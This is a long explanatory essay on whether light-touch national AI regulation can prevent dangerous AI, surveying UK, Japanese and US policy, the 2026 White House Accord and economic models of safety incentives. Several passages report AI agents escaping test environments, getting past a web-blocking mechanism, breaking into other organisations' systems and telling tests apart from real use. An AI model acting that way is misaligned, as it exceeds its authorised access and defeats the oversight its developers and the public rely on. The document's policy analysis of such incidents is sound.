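# Can light-touch national regulation prevent dangerous AI development?

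## What light-touch AI regulation is and what it is meant to prevent

Light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is national policy that leaves safety decisions mainly to the companies developing AI, and relies on their voluntary commitments and on existing law. It matters most for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Supporters want to spare a fast-moving industry from rules that might turn out useless or harmful. Critics doubt that competing companies will take enough care when a mistake could hurt millions of people.

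A light-touch government holds back from adding rules written specifically for AI, though how many rules it holds back can vary. AI companies are still subject to many existing laws. A developer that defrauds its investors or leaks its customers' personal data is legally accountable, whether or not any statute mentions AI.

### A scale of intervention

The lightest approach is for a government to write no AI-specific rules and rely on general law. Britain is close to this. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a framework of existing laws and regulators for fields such as data protection, competition, product safety and employment, with no single AI statute. Voluntary commitments go slightly further. Companies make public safety promises but face no legal penalty for breaking them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,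 Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from over 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risk as their models improve.

Disclosure duties go further, because they require companies to tell the government or the public something, though not to build anything differently. The British government, for example, is considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A hospital that loses its patient records to a faulty AI agent, for instance, can sue for negligence. Required private audits make companies have an outsider check a system before it causes harm. In 2023 New York City began to bar employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor had tested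 it for bias.

Under licensing, a company needs permission before it acts, as a nuclear reactor operator does. The regulator may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Limits on development are stricter still. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, told the BBC on December 6, 2026 that AI training should pause, and a law requiring a pause would be one such limit. Treaties are at the far end of the range because they bind several countries at once, although their terms can be mild. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on what developers may build.

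Whether a policy counts as light-touch depends in practice on who decides that a model is safe enough to train or release. Having no AI-specific rules, relying on voluntary commitments and relying on ordinary liability all leave that decision to the developer, so they are fully light-touch. A disclosure duty is a borderline case. It is a binding rule (a legal duty backed by a penalty or an order), but it leaves the decision to the developer, and some people who favor a light touch accept it. A policy is no longer light-touch if a company must satisfy an auditor or a regulator before it can train or release a model.

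### The dangerous outcomes

Some of the harms that regulation is meant to prevent start with someone misusing AI on purpose. AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use them in their operations. The models are quickly getting better at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Biological weapons are the other main worry about misuse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It is hard to assess how far the practical difficulty of laboratory work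 still protects the public.

Other harms can occur without a malicious user. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can cause damage by accident while doing its assigned task. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Such an accident becomes loss of control when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, which is old for this field. They also found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability.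 By October 2026 the British government was looking at how to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control.

These outcomes differ from the everyday harms of AI products, such as a biased lending decision, a privacy leak or bad advice from a chatbot. Existing law handles everyday harms better because the victim and the company are usually known, the company can pay for the damage, and similar cases recur often enough for courts and regulators to learn from them. Even so, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with current protections. But a wrongly refused loan can still be put right, which is not true of the release of a pathogen.

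### Why a careful company may still take too much risk

The main economic argument against leaving safety to developers rests on externalities, which are harms an action causes to people other than whoever decides to take it.

Take an invented case. A developer can spend $20 million on extra testing, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. One percent of $10 billion is $100 million, so for society as a whole the testing is a bargain. But suppose the developer expects to bear only 5 percent of the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. Then its own expected saving is $5 million. It would lose $15 million by testing, and if it looks only at its own accounts it will skip the test. In general, the test pays for the company only if

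reduction in probability × total harm × share the company bears > cost of the test.

With these figures, the company's share would have to be above 20 percent.

A 5 percent share may sound contrived, but a company can arrive there even if the law makes it liable for everything. Companies have less reason to invest in safety, Bengio and colleagues argue, when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. Each of these can be put into the example:

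- Diffuse harm is spread thinly. If an outage costs ten million people $50 each, most of them will not bother to sue. Say that victims claim for half of the total damage.
- Harm that is hard to trace leaves victims without a defendant. A cyberattack might involve one company's model, another company's application and a criminal whom the police never find. Say that courts connect a quarter of the claims to the developer.
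- Delayed harm costs a company less in today's money. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years counts as about 39 cents now.

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.25 by 0.39 gives roughly 0.05, the 5 percent of the example.

Harm from AI is especially hard to trace because responsibility is spread over the developer of the model, the builder of the application, the business that deploys it and the user, and developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. An outsider may be unable to show which design choice led to the harm, or whether a more careful company would have chosen differently. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harm from AI. They also argue that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

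This argument shows that a developer can act sensibly by its own standards and still take risks that the public would refuse, but it does not show how far the risks a developer would accept exceed those the public would. A disaster would also damage a developer's reputation, might drive away its best staff, and could bring on the strict regulation it hoped to avoid, so the developer may well bear a larger share of the harm than lawsuits alone suggest. A government will also not necessarily do better than a flawed market. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, and major legislation usually takes years.

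### What "prevent" can mean

People who ask whether a policy can prevent dangerous AI may have different standards in mind. The most modest is that the policy makes it less likely. The testing in the example meets this standard by halving the risk of an accident. But the remaining risk adds up over repeated releases. A developer that makes twenty such releases, each with an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, has about an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.99²⁰).

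A government can also limit the damage by making society harder to hurt. In two British pilot projects, AI helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such work helps no matter which country the attacker's model came from. It also requires nothing of developers, so it fits easily with light-touch regulation.

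Ruling out an outcome is far harder. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. No test or audit can therefore bring the risk to zero. For some systems, the only sure way to prevent harm is not to build them, which works only if nobody else builds them either. Developers also cannot recall open-weight models after release, because anyone can download their trained parameters.

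The right standard depends on how bad the outcome would be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes, which might strike around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity would never recover its full potential. Societies have learned to manage most technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. That requires survivors who are able to correct them, so Grey and Segerie want existential risks prevented in advance. Anyone who takes these risks seriously can object to light-touch regulation even if developers behave well on average, because one failure would be enough to cause permanent harm. Someone who expects accidents to be bad but recoverable can reasonably accept regulation that only makes them less likely and improves defenses against them.

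### Japan and the United Kingdom

The United States is the most important country to rely on voluntary oversight, but other governments have adopted similar policies. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. The act sets out basic policies and principles and, according to the law firm White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, contains no monetary penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* classes it as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that gives national direction instead of detailed rules, and traces it to Japan's long habit of governing through non-binding guidelines. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* repeated the aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but also warned of AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on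 their own.

Four months later the government was preparing to change course. Under a November 18 outline, providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report to the state if criminals could misuse their systems for cyberattacks or for terrorism using weapons such as biological or chemical agents. The duty would extend to foreign companies, according to the Japanese-language article *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that a government panel outlined a draft bill with penalties on November 27. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and the maximum prison term at one year.

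The fine would be tiny for a frontier developer, around 3 percent of the cost of the extra testing in the example above. It would also punish defiance of the government, such as ignoring an order, rather than the harm itself. Most of the bill's force would therefore come from the threat of prison and the power to give orders and inspect premises. If the bill passes, Japan's regulation will no longer fit the definition of light-touch, at least for the most capable systems. The bill is still a draft, and the 2025 act has no penalties.

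Britain arrived at light-touch regulation by not legislating. Rishi Sunak's government split the scrutiny of AI between existing regulators, and his successor Keir Starmer promised new laws but moved slowly. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which sets out the government's program of legislation, included no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). One advantage of relying on existing regulators is their knowledge of their sectors, since a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI office would. But many of them lack the necessary money, powers and technical expertise, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. A frontier model is also not specific to one sector, and it may cause harm before any business in a regulated sector has bought it.

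AISI partly fills that gap, but it is not a regulator and tests new models only with developers' permission. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment, and recommended laws to provide all three. The government has taken only a small step toward them. On October 19 it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will reach an agreement in November 2027, according to Business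 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain might lose access to the best models. Constantin reports that officials have a similar worry that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. This is a serious argument for a country in Britain's position, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who counts voluntary testing as a safeguard. If the government must avoid legislating to keep its access, developers have a good deal of power over the terms of their own oversight.

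Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replies that Parliament can still set conditions for AI sold in Britain. It can, and the British market may be large enough for developers to comply. But conditions of sale would not stop someone abroad from using an unsafe model to attack a British hospital, and would do little about an accident during training in California. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so only those two governments have direct authority over how most of them are made.

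## How the United States came to rely on voluntary oversight

The United States has never had a national law on the safety of frontier AI. Joe Biden's administration began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

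That October, Biden's Executive Order 14110 legally required developers of the largest models to notify the government when they trained one and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not give the government power to stop a training run or a release.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. Donald Trump canceled Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told officials to look for actions under it that might hold back American AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

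The Trump administration kept one piece of Biden's policy, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, the body had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models. Since the agreements were voluntary, CAISI could examine a model only if its developer allowed it.

The White House followed with its own program, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. The plan opens with the claim that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its more than 90 actions are meant to speed up innovation, build data centers and power plants, and strengthen America's position abroad. Removing "red tape and onerous regulation" comes first, but the plan also addresses safety. It includes research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control, and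 it makes the government responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

Almost all of this is work for federal agencies. Under the plan, an official who found that a new model could help someone build a weapon could warn the developer but could not order it to do anything.

### Blocking state laws

Without national rules, only the states could impose binding ones, and the administration's allies in Congress wanted to prevent that. They turned to preemption, a national law or policy that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband funding.

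On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise to shorten the ban to five years had just collapsed, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted with the majority once it was clear the ban would fail. Still, hardly any senators were willing to go on record in favor of blocking state rules without national rules to replace them.

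States continued to legislate. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. American developers therefore face some binding rules, but California lets them decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

On December 11, 2025, Trump tried again to block state AI laws, using an executive order instead of going through Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, and Congress had passed no AI law that would override them, so the order had to work indirectly. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI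 laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects. New York's governor still signed a law similar to California's later that month.

The White House (2026) published its proposal to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on March 20. The proposal is fairly strict about everyday harms to children. Services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect consumers, decide where data centers may go and set rules for their own use of AI.

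By contrast, states could not regulate frontier development at all, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. Congress should rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write rules for AI.

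The argument for preemption is reasonable. A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so a strict California law in effect governs what Texans can buy, though they had no vote on it. Complying with fifty different sets of requirements would also be hardest for small companies, which can afford fewer lawyers. Congress has accepted such reasoning before, when it gave a national regulator authority over the safety of aircraft design so that airliners would not have to meet a different standard in each state.

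But aviation has that national regulator, and the March framework creates no equivalent for frontier AI. No existing sector regulator is responsible for how a company trains a general-purpose model. If Congress adopted the framework as written, the states would lose the power to regulate frontier development and nobody else would gain it. The clause on other people's crimes could matter as much. A developer already bears only part of the harm when a criminal uses its model, and if "penalize" covers lawsuits for damages, the developer's share under state law could fall to zero.

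Light-touch regulation keeps the government out of developers' way, as its supporters often say, but it has also involved using federal power against the states. The federal government threatened to sue them, withhold their money and take away a power they already had. A state legislature that requires AI companies to report accidents is doing what legislatures do for many other industries, and stopping it takes an act of national government. Someone who opposes AI rules because they distrust government power therefore has no easy reason to favor federal preemption of state rules. The case for preemption has to rest on the claim that the state rules are bad or that the national interest requires uniformity.

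Congress had not enacted the framework when events pushed the administration in another direction.

### Why Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software extremely quickly and precisely. The company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. According to Axios, Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities while Chinese developers tried to catch up.

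Until then the administration could dismiss most talk of AI danger as speculation that might make American companies lose their lead. A tool for breaking into computer systems was harder to dismiss, because security officials had dealt with that kind of threat for decades and the government's own systems were among those at risk. Anthropic's restraint was also of limited use, since it did not bind the next company that reached the same capability, and GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks.

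The government also wanted to use Mythos. Two months earlier the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Now White House officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around that designation and use the company's new models. The developers had reason to cooperate because they wanted to get their tools to the people who defend computer networks. Axios reports that they also saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

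On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI could now evaluate these companies' models before and after public release. The White House was also discussing further steps, including a formal government review of every new model. Some officials preferred a weaker version, in which the government would see new models first but could not block their release.

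### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the weaker version, Executive Order 14409, at the start of June 2026. Under the order, developers can submit their most capable models to the government for testing up to 30 days before release, but they do not have to. The threshold that determines which models the tests cover is classified.

Officials then spent two months on a framework for the tests and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. The White House had no plans to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). They had reason to, because a company cannot easily prepare for a test when only its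 larger rivals have read the rules.

Some secrecy is sensible here. Hostile states could use a list of the exact hacking skills that worry the government, or the questions in a test for knowledge of biological weapons. But the White House could have kept the questions secret and published the rest, such as how long a test lasts, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. Withholding this information weakens the whole arrangement, because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks only its reputation, and its reputation is safe if outsiders can't tell what it agreed to do.

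The order also has a gap in timing. It concerns the weeks before a public release, but many of the summer's most alarming incidents happened during the developers' own testing. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents. A government test shortly before release can come too late to prevent such accidents.

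### What the Accord contains

By September some industry leaders, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, were suggesting slower development. Trump invited them to lunch at the White House on September 29, and that evening he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact he had signed with six executives. The document contains less than its name suggests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI.

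Amodei signed for Anthropic, its president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The sixth signatory was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

The text fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it. The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then put in place "four layers of controls and audits":

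1. Internal controls track what the models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The controls apply during both training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team, with the authority to do so, checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
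3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as the models improve. They accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually do well to make the steps binding, and said that they were committed to them either way.

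The Accord includes no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". It also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI or how capable their models may become, even though worries about speed had helped bring about the meeting. Trump had ruled out such limits that morning, when he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

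Unlike the June order, the Accord covers the whole life of a model. A company that followed it would watch for break-ins during training and testing. The Accord also involves an outside auditor, but it remains fully light-touch because the company does not need the auditor's approval to train or release anything. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the Accord does not require the board to show the report to the public or the government.

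### The argument over the Accord

Trump defended the pact by arguing that the companies could be trusted to control themselves and had every reason to. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). He also saw AI as a race with China in which there would be no second place, so in his view any rule that slowed American developers had a serious drawback. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

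Huang made the commercial argument, saying, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A hospital or bank will not hand its systems to an agent that might break into someone else's, so a developer that neglects safety should lose business. This incentive works best for failures that customers can see and that happen often enough to affect their choices. It offers less protection against rare disasters, because a careless company may have an excellent record until one happens.

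A voluntary pact is also faster than legislation. The signatories agreed on these four layers within weeks of the incidents that prompted them, while Congress had spent years on AI without passing any rules for frontier developers. The signatories can also revise their standards at their regular meetings, which is useful when models change every few months. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord balances regulation with room for innovation, and that companies need this room to make their models safer as well as more capable.

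Amodei signed the Accord but was less enthusiastic than Sacks. He called it "a start" and told reporters that AI "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". His signature is therefore weak evidence that the Accord is sufficient. A developer that wants stricter rules for everyone loses little by agreeing to mild ones in the meantime, particularly if it already follows them.

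Much of the Accord described existing practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers already had such internal controls, and that these do not always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its models got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web and then breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The outside auditor and the board committee may therefore be the more valuable parts of the pact. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff, months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. A committee that hears directly from safety staff lets such warnings reach the board even if executives dismiss them.

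The most fundamental objection comes from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he argues that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording supports him, because the auditor must determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate.

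Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 95 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. An honest and competent auditor tests it, finds that it blocks 95 percent, and reports that it works as intended. The public might want 99.9 percent, but it was not the auditor's job to judge that. The developer also chooses its auditor and can decide how much of its work the auditor sees. The audit is still useful, because many accidents happen when a safeguard does not do what its designers think it does, and an outsider can catch that. But this kind of audit cannot show that the public would accept the remaining risk.

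Another critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Trump also seemed to think the companies needed some supervision. He talked of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. But the Accord gives such a committee no powers. A later section examines the companies' record on keeping their word.

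The Accord's terms are more specific than many earlier promises and include an outside audit. But the Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments in one respect. Biden's officials presented those commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, whereas the Accord's signatories said in 2026 only that a law might make sense at some point.

### The midterms and the new Congress

The midterm elections of November 3 made a law somewhat more likely, because Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the result could bring a national standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and Smith links the fall to the new balance of power, but investors had other worries that week,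 and share prices are a poor guide to future legislation.

The new majority can conduct oversight on its own. Its committees can call executives to testify, demand documents and ask to see the testing framework that the White House has kept private. Hearings do not bind developers, but they could supply some of the public scrutiny that voluntary commitments depend on.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would have to win over many Republicans. The elections have also made the March framework less likely to become law, since a Democratic Congress is unlikely to block state laws without getting something in return.

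That leaves room for a bargain in which the states give up some of their power over frontier AI in exchange for binding national rules from Congress. The idea already has supporters. In the same week as the June executive order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a draft of the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's central proposal as "reverse federalism", which means writing recent and pending state laws into national law. Trump would have to drop his opposition to new rules for developers, but he has already signed a document that allows for them.

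## The case for leaving safety to developers and markets

The Trump administration defends light-touch regulation largely as a way to stay ahead of China. Economists and libertarian writers make a broader case, most of which would still apply if no other country were developing AI. Their arguments are independent of one another, so someone who distrusts AI companies may still conclude that regulators would do worse.

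### What regulators cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a small piece of the necessary knowledge. A shipping agent knows which boats will sail half empty next week, and by the time a ministry collected such facts, they would be out of date. Hayek thought prices solve this "knowledge problem". When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

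The people who train an AI model know far more about it than any official does. They know which safeguards failed last week and what they have tried since. An official may hear about those failures months later, after the developer has replaced the model.

Rules also need categories, which can be wrong from the start. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a law might label all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk", although some of it makes decisions about people and some only turns scanned forms into text.

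In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission first. In his view, a government should step in beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and should otherwise deal with problems as they appear. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, whereas licensing puts it on the developer.

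On this view, people learn more from using a technology than from planning for it. For example, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

But the Bing case also shows that developers do not always understand their own products. Hayek compared planners with people who had first-hand knowledge of the facts, and nobody has such knowledge of what a new frontier model will do. His solution also depends on prices. A developer tries not to waste chips and engineers' time because it pays for them, but it has no similar reason to avoid slightly raising the chance of an epidemic, for which it pays nothing.

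Regulators can avoid part of the knowledge problem by requiring a result instead of a method. They don't need to understand a developer's safeguards to require that its agents not break into other people's computers. Thierer's supporters can reply that hacking is already illegal, and that governments lack the expertise to judge before release whether a model will do it. This is a good argument against detailed licensing but a poor one against disclosure requirements, which would leave governments better informed.

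Thierer's exception for serious harm also doesn't settle whether frontier AI is covered. People who worry about catastrophe think they have already made a compelling case that it is. If he wants stronger evidence than theirs, it might not be available until a disaster happens.

### Why companies might pay for safety

Knowledge helps only if a developer has a reason to act on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the pursuit of profit can provide one. The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use its AI. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. When this happens, the agencies face fines or a damaged reputation, but the provider does not.

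The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data that goes into it. If *s* is the total amount behind an agency's chatbot, the agency's cost per sale is

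a + b / s^β.

Here *a* represents the costs that more safety data cannot reduce, *b* is the size of the accident costs that it can reduce, and *β* determines how quickly those accident costs fall. The provider's data has less weight than the agency's own because it is less relevant to selling holidays.

An agency keeps adding data until the last piece costs as much as it saves. Let *λ* be the price of a piece of data, and *A* the amount of profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. The agency then stops at

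s = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Agencies therefore invest more in safety when accidents are expensive, safety data is cheap and the market is large. The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it also has a reason to invest because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Agencies invest less when the provider invests more, but the total never falls.

Tsoy's main result concerns competition. Suppose the companies coordinated to earn as much as possible between them. The agencies would then add less safety data than they do as rivals. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are only changing hands. Competition makes *A* larger than it would be for a coordinated industry, by a factor of

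(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and a similarity of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If *β* is 1, the agencies end up with 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit.

Maximum profit is a low standard, so Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that would maximize market welfare, the combined benefit to the companies and their customers. Agencies also invest more than this level if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. In the example, they invest about 9 percent more. If their services were less similar, with γ at 0.5, they would invest about 3 percent less than it.

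This supports light-touch regulation, since it means competing companies can provide plenty of safety without a rule. But more competitors do not always bring more safety. In the example, going from two agencies to five cuts the safety data behind each chatbot by about 20 percent, as long as the agencies are still adding their own, because each agency earns less and has less to protect. With very many agencies, the total rises again because the provider has so many customers for each improvement that it supplies all the safety data itself.

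The provider may also invest too little, because each agency bargains alone and pays for only part of what it gains from a safer model. If the provider captures half the gain through a flat subscription fee, and the usefulness of its data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount, it will collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, but each has to pay separately for work the provider could have done once for everyone. According to Tsoy, a moderate safety standard for the provider would raise the industry's profits in this situation, while a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market, so this model of market incentives supports mild regulation.

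The most important limit is that market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to people who are not compensated. An appendix adds such harm for consumers, and the same algebra works for bystanders. If enough safety training could eliminate the harm, the agencies' 9 percent surplus of safety data would become a shortfall once uncompensated harm exceeded about a fifth of their own accident costs. Under the same assumption, if the agencies bore only 5 percent of the total harm, like the developer that had no reason to pay for a $20 million test, the right amount of safety data would be 3.8 times what they choose.

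Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and models only lesser errors, which become steadily rarer with more data. The model also includes no reward for releasing a product first. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of chatbots giving bad advice, but is of little use for assessing the risk of agents escaping from a test.

Self-driving cars offer some evidence that safety is good for business. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record, with more aggressive rivals. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise was due to shut down in 2025. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its license, so regulation, not just the market, penalized its carelessness. Crashes are also easy to trace to a car company, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan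 and Kapoor think market forces were arguably not enough to make social media companies careful.

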